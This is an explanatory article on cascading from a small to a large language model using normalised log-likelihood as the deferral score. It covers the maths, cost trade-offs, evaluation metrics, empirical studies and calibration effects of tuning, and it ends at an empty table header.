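# Confidence-based deferral from a small language model to a large one: does normalised log-likelihood predict when the small model is wrong?

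## What is confidence-based deferral, and how is the score computed?

Large language models answer more questions correctly than small ones, but each answer costs more to produce. Many questions are easy enough for a small model, so a cascade runs a small model on every query first and calls a large model only for some of them. Deferral means discarding the small model's answer and sending the query to the large model. In confidence-based deferral, the system defers a query when the small model's confidence in its answer falls below a set threshold.

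The confidence measure that takes the least extra computation uses probabilities the model already computes while writing its answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The normalised log-likelihood, or "the score" for short, is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens it wrote. Computing it requires no second model, further training or labelled data. However, a low score may not be a good warning of a wrong answer, because the probabilities are for which token comes next and depend only indirectly on whether the answer is true.

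### From next-token probabilities to the score

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word is probably "blue" or "green" and probably not "refrigerator". A neural model first computes a raw value, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so that the resulting probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The model writes one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next.

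The chain rule of probability links these steps to the answer as a whole. For a query x and an answer of N tokens y₁, …, y_N,

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p(y_N \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{N-1})$$

Each factor is at most 1, so the product shrinks as the answer grows, and for a long text it becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. Programmers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. That sum is the summed log-likelihood. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the score:

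$$s(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The division keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, though it has side effects of its own.

If the small model gives the four tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.95, their natural logarithms are -0.105, -0.223, -0.693 and -0.051, which add up to about -1.07. Dividing by four gives a score of about -0.27. With a threshold of -0.25, the cascade defers this query because the score is too low. Exponentiating the score gives the geometric mean of the four probabilities, 0.76, while the threshold corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.78. The third token accounts for almost two thirds of the sum. If its probability had been 0.6 instead of 0.5, the score would have been -0.22 and the cascade would have kept the small model's answer.

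The score is another form of perplexity, which *N-Grams and Language Models* (Singh, 2024) defines as the Nth root of the inverse probability of a text. This equals the exponential of minus the score, so the perplexity in the example is 1.31. Researchers usually compute perplexity on human-written text to compare models, whereas a cascade uses the score to compare answers that the same small model generated.

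A deferral threshold is valid only for the scoring convention it was set under. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (Wang, Augenstein and colleagues, 2024) puts a minus sign in front of the average, so a high value means "defer"; the rule is otherwise identical. Conventions can also differ on whether to count the end marker, a special token that the model produces to stop and that has a probability like any other token. Jurafsky and Martin explain that without such a marker, the probabilities add up to 1 separately for each sentence length and not over all sentences together. If the end marker in the example had a probability of 0.99, counting it as a fifth token would move the score from -0.27 to -0.22, and the cascade would keep the answer it would otherwise have deferred.

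The score also depends on the decoding method, which is how the system picks each token from the model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. If the system instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will sometimes pick an unlikely one, which lowers the score. The same query can then stay with the small model on one run and go to the large model on the next.

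### From Chow's reject option to language models

The idea of declining to answer when confidence is low is older than language models. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) dates it to 1957, when C. K. Chow was working on character recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best possible rejection rule and derives the general relation between a system's error rate and its rejection rate.

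Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c, and let p be the probability that the system's best guess is right. Answering then has an expected loss of 1 - p, so the system should reject whenever p is below 1 - c. If the loss from a rejection is a fifth of the loss from an error, the cut-off is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this case to point out that once p is known to exceed 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96, because the rule depends only on which side of the cut-off p lies.

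When a model rejects a case, something else has to handle it. *Learning with Rejection* mentions further medical tests, and telephone systems that pass a caller to a human representative. In a two-model cascade, a larger model handles the cases that the smaller one rejects.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the class probabilities are known exactly, but in practice a system has only estimates, as Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) stress in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. They showed that when the estimates contain errors, a separate threshold for each class can do better than a single one. On satellite-style images of farmland with five classes of ground cover, their separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at the same rejection rates. However, they chose the thresholds on the test data, which biases the comparison in their favour.

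Later work treated the reject option as part of selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains or hands the case over. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe the central trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and risk, its error rate on those cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied the framework to neural networks. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out the usual method, which combines a confidence function with a threshold. An operator can set an acceptable risk and try to maximise coverage, or set the coverage and try to minimise risk.

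In a cascade, the deferral rate is the share of queries that go to the large model, and coverage is 1 minus that rate. A cascade's error count includes the large model's mistakes on deferred queries, whereas selective prediction leaves abstentions out of the count.

Cascades have a long history in computer vision, where fast early classifiers rejected images that clearly did not contain the object. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, describe the confidence-based version as a loop that runs the models in order of increasing compute and stops at the first whose highest class probability exceeds its threshold. The method works with existing models without retraining them.

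Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, applied Chow's rule to generated text, calling the summed log-likelihood Chow-Sum and the normalised version Chow-Average. A classifier produces one probability distribution over a fixed list of labels, and the probability of the chosen label estimates the chance that it is right. A language model produces a series of distributions, and the probability of its answer is the probability of one exact string. "Paris" and "It is Paris" are equally good answers to a question about the capital of France, but the probability is divided between them. Chow's guarantee therefore does not carry over to generated text, and the score has to be justified by how well it performs.

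### Deferring after an answer and routing before one

A system can also choose between models before either one answers. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes routing, which picks a model from the query alone, from cascading, which first gets an answer and then decides whether it is good enough. RouteLLM, one of the routers the paper surveys, learns from human preferences to estimate how likely a strong model is to beat a weak one on a given query.

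A router chooses a model using only the question, while a cascade runs the small model first and can also use its output to decide whether to defer. The cascade therefore runs the small model even on queries where its answer will be discarded, and the user has to wait for both models in turn when a query is deferred.

Some cascades, such as FrugalGPT, which Moslem and Kelleher also describe, use a separate small network instead of token probabilities. This network reads the query and the answer and rates the answer's reliability. The score discussed here requires the small model's probabilities, which are easy to get when the operator runs that model itself. It uses nothing from the large model, so the operator can access that model through another company's interface.

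### What a cascade costs

Write c_S for the small model's average cost per query, c_L for the large model's, and D for the deferral rate. The small model runs on every query and the large one only on the deferred share, so

$$\text{average cost} = c_S + D \cdot c_L$$

Sending everything to the large model costs c_L. The cascade is cheaper as long as c_S + D·c_L is less than c_L, and it stops saving money at

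$$D^{*} = 1 - \frac{c_S}{c_L}$$

If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, a cascade is cheaper than using the large model alone as long as it defers fewer than 90% of queries. At a deferral rate of 30%, the cascade costs 40% as much as the large model alone. A router that sent the same 30% directly to the large model would skip the small model on those queries and cost 37% as much, plus the cost of running the router.

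A cascade of two models of very different sizes breaks even only when it defers nearly every query. Wang and colleagues approximate the computation per token as twice a model's parameter count. Gupta and colleagues tested the FLAN-T5 family, which ranges from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. For answers of equal length, the smallest model therefore uses about 0.7% as much computation as the largest, and a cascade of the two would save computation up to a deferral rate of about 99%.

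Answers often differ in length, though. Moslem and Kelleher warn that a terse model and a wordy one can have the same cost per token even though the wordy one costs far more per request. A small model that costs a tenth as much per token but writes five times as many tokens has a cost ratio of one half, so its cascade breaks even at a deferral rate of 50%. The formula also assumes that deferred queries cost no more than average to run on the large model. If they are harder and need longer answers that cost one and a half times the average, the break-even rate in the first example falls from 90% to 60%.

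The break-even deferral rate, D*, takes only money into account. A cascade that defers at close to this rate costs nearly as much as sending every query to the large model, but the small model still answers some of the queries. This makes sense only if the small model does at least as well as the large one on those queries. In practice, useful deferral rates are well below D*.

### Ranking, deferral curves and calibration

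Several measures describe how good a confidence score is, and they can give conflicting results. The invented example below lists six queries from the lowest score to the highest. For each query, the last two columns give the cascade's accuracy after deferring that query and all those above it, and the expected accuracy after deferring the same number of queries at random.

| Query | Score | Geometric mean | Small model | Large model | Cascade accuracy | Deferral by lot |
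|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -0.51 | 0.60 | wrong | wrong | 50% | 56% |
| B | -0.36 | 0.70 | wrong | right | 67% | 61% |
| C | -0.22 | 0.80 | right | right | 67% | 67% |
| D | -0.16 | 0.85 | wrong | right | 83% | 72% |
| E | -0.11 | 0.90 | right | right | 83% | 78% |
| F | -0.05 | 0.95 | right | right | 83% | 83% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The small model has three right answers and three wrong ones, which makes nine right-wrong pairs. The score orders all of them correctly except one, where C, a right answer, scores below D, a wrong one. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

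The deferral curve plots the cascade's accuracy against its deferral rate as the threshold changes. In this example, it starts at the small model's accuracy of 50% and ends at the large model's 83%. Random deferral, which sends the same share of queries to the large model but picks them at random, gives a straight line between those two points. A score is useful only where its curve lies above that line. A threshold of -0.25 defers A and B and gives an accuracy of 67%, compared with 61% for random deferral. A slightly lower threshold defers only A and does worse than random deferral, because both models got A wrong and accuracy stays at 50%. AUROC doesn't capture this because it is calculated without the large model's answers.

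Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, but this number can mislead because it mostly reflects how good the two models are. In Gupta and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the normalised score had an area of 0.964 on IMDb film reviews, which was 1.15% better than random deferral. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the area was only 0.087, yet that was 3.57% better than random. Moslem and Kelleher report a similar criticism by Wu and colleagues (2026), who argue that such summaries conflate a router's ability to distinguish queries with how well a chosen threshold suits the operator's needs, and can give a system a high score merely because its large model is strong.

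Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The geometric means in the table average 0.80, but the small model is right only half the time. Read as probabilities of being right, they are therefore badly overconfident, even though they rank the queries well. Cubing every value lowers the average to 0.55, much closer to the model's accuracy, without changing the order of the queries. The AUROC and the deferral curve also stay the same, provided the operator cubes the threshold too. A calibration map is a function, fitted on labelled examples, that makes this kind of correction systematically by turning a raw score into an estimated probability of error.

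The opposite failure is also possible. If all six answers have a confidence of 0.5, the calibration is perfect because half of them are right. But the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate the queries, so the cascade can only defer all of them or none.

An operator with a fixed budget can defer the lowest-scoring 30% of queries, which requires only a good ranking. Applying Chow's cut-off of 0.8 requires scores that match the probability of a correct answer. In the table, that cut-off keeps C, D, E and F, whose confidence averages 0.88, but only three of the four are correct.

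## How well does the score separate a small model's wrong answers from its right ones?

On factual questions, the score has an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.83 for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, where 0.5 is chance. This is enough to beat random deferral, but on a hard exam the gain is only a few percentage points of accuracy. The score works best on short answers. There is little evidence for models of around 1 billion parameters, and it is partly contradictory.

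### Results for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters

Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, measured the AUROC of the score for three models released before 2025. Each model answered between 931 and 999 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, and 500 from TriviaQA, which asks for short free-text answers. For comparison, Nguyen trained a classifier on MMLU-Pro to predict from the question alone whether the small model would answer correctly. The table gives the AUROC of the score and of the classifier.

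| Small model | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Score, MMLU-Pro | Classifier, MMLU-Pro | Score, TriviaQA | Classifier, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 43.7% | 0.714 | 0.664 | 0.828 | 0.564 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2% | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.800 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.5% | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 0.562 |

Nguyen's abstract gives the highest TriviaQA value as 0.833, but the highest per-model result is 0.828. The three per-model results average 0.782, which matches Nguyen's overall TriviaQA figure, so 0.833 is probably an error. On MMLU-Pro, the 95% confidence intervals for the score's results are about ±0.035.

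All three models have a higher AUROC on TriviaQA than on MMLU-Pro, and guessing probably explains part of the difference. With ten options, a model that guesses is right 10% of the time, and its correct guesses should score no higher than its wrong ones. Suppose Mistral got some questions right without guessing and picked an option at random on the rest. To reach 30.5% accuracy, it would have to get 22.8% of the questions right without guessing and another 7.7% by luck, so about a quarter of its right answers would be lucky guesses. Even a score that perfectly separated the guesses from the other answers would have an AUROC of only 0.87. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.93 for Qwen. TriviaQA offers no answer options, so lucky guesses are much rarer.

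The MMLU-Pro results also depend on another model's judgement of which answers were right. Nguyen's program searched each answer for the letter of the chosen option and, when it failed to find one, passed the answer to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to judge. This happened for 74% of Qwen's answers, 76% of Llama's and 97% of Mistral's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged a sample of 100 answers and disagreed with Opus on 13% of them. If the judging errors are unrelated to the score, they pull the AUROC towards 0.5, and the true values are somewhat higher than the reported ones. But if the judge tends to accept fluent answers, its errors would favour high-scoring answers and inflate the AUROC. Nguyen puts the resulting uncertainty at about 0.05 in either direction.

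For TriviaQA, the program checked whether each answer contained the reference answer. These results don't depend on a judge, so they are the stronger evidence that the score works, though only for short factual answers. Nguyen tested no reasoning, creative or multi-turn tasks.

### Comparison with a classifier trained on questions

Nguyen's classifier is a logistic regression trained on 1,000 labelled questions per small model. Its input is an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Like a router, it does not use the small model's answer.

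On MMLU-Pro, the classifier did about as well as the score. The score had a statistically significant lead only on Qwen. According to the abstract, the classifier never exceeds the score, but it was slightly ahead on Llama, by 0.662 to 0.650, a difference well within the margin of error. With very few training examples, the classifier's results were mostly noise. After training on 25 questions, its AUROC was 0.757 on Qwen and 0.484 on Mistral, and its results became reasonably stable only at 250 to 500 questions.

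On TriviaQA, the classifier fell close to chance while the score improved. Nguyen's explanation is that the classifier had learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro question are hard, and this helped little with trivia. The score depends on how the small model writes its answer, so it needs no examples of the new kind of question.

The comparison is less conclusive about routers in general, because Nguyen modelled the classifier on RouteLLM but left out its human preference data and more complex models. A router trained on many kinds of question might also generalise better than one trained on a single exam.

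The score also beat the other untrained signals in the study. On MMLU-Pro, asking the small model beforehand whether it could answer correctly gave AUROCs of 0.562 to 0.638. Averaging this signal with the score gave a lower AUROC than the score alone for all three models.

### What the AUROC is worth in accuracy

Nguyen also reports how accurate a cascade would be on MMLU-Pro at several deferral rates, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the large model. Averaged over the three small models, accuracy rises from 35.8% with no deferral to 78.7% when every query goes to the large model. The paper gives no figures for random deferral, but they follow from these two endpoints. If D is the deferral rate,

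$$\text{accuracy with random deferral} = 35.8\% + D \cdot (78.7\% - 35.8\%)$$

At a deferral rate of 20%, this gives 35.8% + 0.2 × 42.9% = 44.4%. Solving the same formula for the deferral rate gives the last column of the table, which is the share of queries that random deferral would have to send to the large model to match the accuracy of deferring by score.

| Deferral rate | Accuracy with the score | Accuracy with random deferral | Gain in points | Random deferral rate for equal accuracy |
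|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% | 0.9 | 22% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% | 2.8 | 47% |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% | 3.6 | 68% |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% | 4.0 | 89% |

These gains are small. Nguyen points out that the cascade keeps 94% of the large model's accuracy when it defers 80% of queries, but random deferral at the same rate would keep 89%. Random deferral would have to send 89% of queries to the large model to match the cascade's accuracy, so using the score avoids about a tenth of those calls.

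A perfect rule would first defer only queries that the small model gets wrong and the large model gets right, so each deferral would add a right answer. These make up at least 42.9% of all queries, because the large model's accuracy is 42.9 points higher. Deferring 20% of queries under a perfect rule would therefore raise accuracy by 20 points to 55.8%, while the score has to defer 40% to reach the same accuracy. At a 20% deferral rate, the score improves on random deferral by 0.9 points, compared with 11.4 for a perfect rule.

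In the same experiment, the score identified a top fifth of queries where deferral helped much less, but it hardly distinguished between the lower four fifths. Deferring the lowest-scoring fifth raises accuracy by 9.5 points, which is 47.5 extra right answers per 100 deferred queries. The next three fifths add 52.5, 46.5 and 45 per 100. The highest-scoring fifth adds only 23, about half the 42.9 added by random deferral. The lowest-scoring fifth gained less than the one above it, perhaps because it contains more questions that the large model also gets wrong.

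The smallest gain, at a deferral rate of 20%, may be overstated. The cascade's figures start from an accuracy of 35.8%, but the three small models' accuracies average 36.8%, and Nguyen doesn't explain the difference. If 36.8% is correct, random deferral would reach 45.2% at that rate, and the score's advantage would almost disappear. At a deferral rate of 80%, the advantage would still be 3.8 points.

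Deferral might work better on TriviaQA, because the AUROC is higher there and the small models answer 55% to 72% of the questions correctly. Nguyen expects larger savings on such tasks but doesn't report a cascade's accuracy on them.

### Comparison with other confidence measures

In *Confident or Seek Stronger*, Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison. They tested eight confidence measures on eight small models from 2024, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and 14 datasets covering mathematics, common sense, conversation and general knowledge. The large models were Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini. One of the confidence measures was perplexity, which ranks answers exactly as the score does.

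Perplexity was consistently among the three best measures. The other two were probes, small neural networks that use the language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. One probe was trained on the same dataset it was tested on, and the other on the remaining 13 datasets. Perplexity required no training. Asking the small model to state its confidence in words or numbers consistently worked badly.

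Chuang and colleagues present their AUROCs only in charts, so their study is better evidence for the ranking of the measures than for the size of the gaps between them. Their formula for perplexity is missing a minus sign, presumably because of a misprint. As written, it would give the least likely answers the highest confidence, which does not fit the good results.

Measures with higher AUROCs generally produced better deferral curves. On the queries where they were most confident, the small models were nearly as accurate as the large ones. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, a 4-billion-parameter model nearly matched GPT-4o mini on the fifth of questions where it was most confident. This matches Nguyen's figures, where the score was most useful for finding queries to keep. Chuang and colleagues also tested whether a threshold carries over to a new dataset, which a good AUROC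 doesn't guarantee.

### Longer answers

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, give exact figures for a wider range of tasks. They tested two older models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B, in their base versions, which have had no training to follow instructions. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), is based on how the average quality of the remaining answers rises as the system rejects the least confident ones. If A is the area under that curve,

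$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 0 means the score does no better than rejecting answers at random, and a PRR of 1 means it does as well as a perfect ranking. Unlike AUROC, PRR can also be used when answers are graded on a scale instead of marked right or wrong.

| Dataset | Task | Mistral 7B | Stable LM 2 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
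| TriviaQA | trivia questions | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exam | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| CoQA | questions about a text, in conversation | 0.29 | 0.24 |

On these four datasets, the score achieved between a quarter and two thirds of the improvement a perfect ranking would bring. As in Nguyen's study, it did better on TriviaQA than on a multiple-choice exam. The summed log-likelihood did slightly better on average for both models, with 0.48 compared with 0.43 for Mistral and 0.43 compared with 0.41 for Stable LM.

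The score became much less useful as answers grew longer. When Vashurin and colleagues pooled all tasks and both models, its PRR was 0.71 for answers of one or two characters, 0.56 for 25 to 85 characters and 0.26 for more than 210. The shortest answers are mostly single letters from the multiple-choice exam, and many of the longest are worked solutions to mathematics problems, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length. On news summaries written by Stable LM, the score's PRR was only 0.02 when another model judged how well each summary agreed with a reference.

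Long texts also mix true and false statements, which a single score for the whole text can't separate. Vashurin and colleagues therefore had several models write biographies, split the texts into individual claims and averaged the log-probabilities within each claim. They used GPT-4 to label which claims were supported. The AUROC was 0.62 for both models that wrote in English and for the one that wrote in Arabic. For Russian and Chinese it was 0.48 and 0.50, no better than chance.

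### Reasoning models

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, studied five of them on the AIME mathematics competitions of 2024 and 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One of their measures is the average log-probability of the most probable token at each step. This would equal the score under greedy decoding, but they sampled the answers, so here the two are only closely related.

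Averaged over the three datasets, this measure had an AUROC of 0.835 for Gemma 4-E4B and 0.728 for Qwen3-8B, the two smallest models. The larger models did not do better overall. GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.631, and Gemma 4-26B had 0.562, barely above chance. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) found similar differences within one model family. The highest token entropy in an answer (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) had an AUROC of 0.92 for Qwen3 4B on a mathematics benchmark, while several entropy measures were close to chance for Qwen3 8B. Neither a model's size nor its family reliably predicts its AUROC, so an operator has to measure it for the model it plans to use.

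Zhou and colleagues also collected hundreds of answers to each question, so they could compare right and wrong answers to the same question. In this comparison, the AUROC fell from 0.728 to 0.479 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.835 to 0.624 for Gemma 4-E4B. The measure mostly distinguishes questions the model tends to get right from questions it tends to get wrong, and is much less useful for predicting whether a particular attempt succeeded.

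This is less of a problem for a cascade than for a system that generates several answers and picks the best. A cascade has one answer per query and only has to choose which queries to defer, so a score that identifies hard questions provides most of what it needs. However, it will tend to miss occasional mistakes on questions that the small model usually gets right.

### Models of around 1 billion parameters

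The score seems to be less reliable for the smallest models, which are the cheapest to run. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, using the geometric mean token probability, which ranks answers exactly as the score does. Within the Qwen3 family, the 14 and 32 billion parameter models did best and the 8 billion model was competitive, but the 0.6 and 1.7 billion models were often close to chance. Post-training, such as instruction tuning, improved the AUROC at every size, so the score may work better in an ordinary chat model than in the base models that Vashurin and colleagues tested.

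The exam's difficulty may partly explain the poor result for tiny models. If a model gets only 15% of ten-option questions right, the earlier calculation implies that nearly two thirds of its right answers are lucky guesses. No confidence score could then have an AUROC much above 0.69. The same model's score might be more informative on easier questions, which are also the ones an operator would want the model to answer.

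Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports a far more negative result. The study covers four small models with between 360 million and about 1 billion parameters, on five benchmarks of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. It uses token entropy, which for a step with token probabilities p_v is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Entropy is 0 when the model gives all its probability to one token and rises as it spreads the probability over more tokens. Mudgal found a mean token entropy below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 settings, for right and wrong answers alike. If this is correct, the models in those settings are almost certain of every token, so every answer has a score close to 0 and the score is useless for telling wrong answers from right ones.

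However, the result conflicts with other data in the same paper. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answers "D" to a multiple-choice question with an entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples for the same question are D, A, B, D and C. Mudgal concludes that repeated sampling reveals uncertainty that token probabilities hide. But a model draws its samples from those same probabilities, so if every token in a short answer is almost certain, repeated samples should be nearly identical. Mudgal puts the token probabilities in these answers above 0.999. With a probability of 0.999 for "D", the chance that three or more of five samples differ from it is about one in 100 million.

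The settings described in the paper don't resolve the conflict:

- Mudgal sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded the least likely tokens. Both choices make samples more alike, not less.
- The entropy calculation used only the 20 most probable tokens, but the letters A to D would be among them if the model were really torn between them. *Entropy Sentinel* also compared this shortcut with the full vocabulary for the model Phi-3.5-mini and found that it typically changed the AUROC by only about 0.002.
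- A long answer could hide one uncertain token in its average. The paper gives answer lengths of two to five tokens in one place and 30 to 120 in another. But the five samples have an entropy of 1.92 bits, and even spread over 120 tokens, this would give a mean of 0.016 bits, not 0.000.

The most likely explanations are an error in the entropy calculation or a difference between the prompts used to calculate the entropy and those used to generate the samples. Mudgal doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

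Each setting also has only 20 to 50 examples, and the 35 settings cover only 20 combinations of small model and dataset, because some small models appear with more than one large model. SmolLM2-360M got 70% right on WinoGrande in one setting and 40% in another. Llama-3.2-1B got 0% right on WinoGrande, where each question has two options and guessing would give about 50%. This suggests that the program often failed to recognise the model's answers, which would make the labels of right and wrong unreliable as well.

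Other studies of Llama-3.2-1B also suggest that its token probabilities probably carry some information. Chuang and colleagues tested it along with seven other models, on datasets that included three of Mudgal's five, and found perplexity to be one of the most consistent measures across models. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, included Llama-3.2-1B among ten models and found that token entropies differed between made-up and accurate answers. Mudgal's result is therefore weak evidence against the score. The near-chance results of Tao and colleagues are a better reason for caution with very small models.

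*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested a related signal, the margin between the two most probable tokens, on 3-billion-parameter models. On 200 TriviaQA questions, its AUROC was 0.718 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.887 for Qwen2.5-3B. But the models got only 12 and 5 questions right (6% and 2.5%), which is surprisingly low next to the 55% to 72% of Nguyen's somewhat larger models on the same dataset. With so few right answers, the AUROC estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for Llama runs from 0.573 to 0.838. An operator measuring the score's AUROC therefore needs a reasonable number of both right and wrong answers, however large the set of questions.

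## Why does the score carry information about correctness, and which errors does it miss?

Pretraining rewards a language model for giving each possible next token a probability that matches how often it occurs. A low score therefore often means the model has not learned the fact it needs and spreads its probability over several candidates. But it can also mean a right answer has several good wordings. The score misses errors where the model gives nearly all its probability to one wrong answer. The tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chat model can make wrong answers look almost certain.

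### How pretraining makes probabilities informative

In pretraining, a model predicts human-written text one token at a time. Its loss for each token (the log loss) is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after a certain kind of question, the next token is "B" 70% of the time and "C" 30% of the time. If the model gives B a probability of p and C the rest, its average loss is

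$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

If only two tokens can follow a context, and token B follows it 70% of the time in the training data, a model that gives B probability p has an expected log loss of −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is 0.61 at p = 0.7, 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 1.39 at p = 0.99. The minimum is at 0.7, so training pushes the probability towards the true frequency and penalises overconfidence heavily. If the answer is one token long and texts of this kind usually give the right answer, the probability of B also approximates the chance that B is right.

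Early evidence for this came from multiple-choice questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that the largest models tested were well calibrated when the answer options were labelled with letters. Calibration depended on the question format and improved when the prompt included a few solved examples.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the argument to longer answers. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce the loss. They assumed that real models reach this point, because pretraining should find any improvement that is easy to learn. Adjusting confidence should be easy to learn if the model can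 predict which answer it will give before it writes the first token. A model can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when a problem takes several steps of working.

Their experiments mostly agree with this. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions, sampling 50 answers to each question and using the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Nearly all pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with 1 billion parameters or fewer. Pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems. On school mathematics, the Qwen2.5 models that could most easily learn to predict their own answers in advance were also the best calibrated.

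### The probability of a wording and the probability of being right

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in a meaning, whereas the score measures the probability of one exact wording. The two are related by

$$p(\text{meaning} \mid x) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{wordings}} p(y \mid x)$$

where the sum covers every wording that expresses the meaning. When the answer has only one possible wording, such as the letter of an option, the two probabilities are the same. Otherwise, as with "Paris" and "It is Paris", each wording gets only a share of the meaning's probability.

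Suppose a user asks the small model who wrote *Frankenstein*. The model gives 96% of its probability to answers that name Mary Shelley, split equally between four wordings. It writes "It was Mary Shelley", which has four tokens and a probability of 0.24, so the score is ln(0.24)/4 = -0.36. The user then asks for the year of the Treaty of Utrecht, and the model answers "1713", which has a probability of 0.6. If the model splits numbers into digits, this answer also has four tokens, so its score is ln(0.6)/4 = -0.13. With a threshold of -0.25, the cascade keeps "1713" and defers the *Frankenstein* question to the large model, even though the small model gave 96% of its probability to Mary Shelley and only 60% to 1713.

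*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) shows how large this effect can be even for very short answers. On tasks with a fixed list of labels, it compares the raw probability of the model's chosen label with the same probability divided by the total for all permitted labels. For Gemma 3 4B on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the raw probability had an AUROC of 0.457, slightly worse than chance, while the divided probability had an AUROC of 0.788. The score would have been useless here, because for a one-token label it ranks answers exactly as the raw probability does.

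The two measures differ only in the total probability of the permitted labels. For Gemma, that total must have varied between questions in a way that hid the difference between right and wrong answers. For GLM-4 9B, dividing by it changed almost nothing (0.833 before and 0.826 after). This correction is easy when queries have a fixed list of possible answers, which open questions lack. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reports that a related remedy, phrasing each candidate answer in several ways, improved the calibration of T5, an older model.

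### What tuning does to token probabilities

Developers tune a pretrained model before they release it as a chat model. Supervised tuning trains it on example answers, using the same log loss as pretraining. Reinforcement learning instead rewards answers that pass a check or get a high rating, and this changes which probabilities are best. In the earlier example, B is right 70% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a model that picks B with probability p has an expected reward of

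$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

This is highest at p = 1, so reinforcement learning pushes the model towards certainty even though B is wrong 30% of the time. Xie and colleagues argue that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, has a similar effect because it rewards widening the gap between the two.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, cite OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) among the early works that found that tuning damages calibration. They measured the effect in newer models on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, using the probabilities of the answer letters. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped into ten confidence bands.

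| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, pretrained | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
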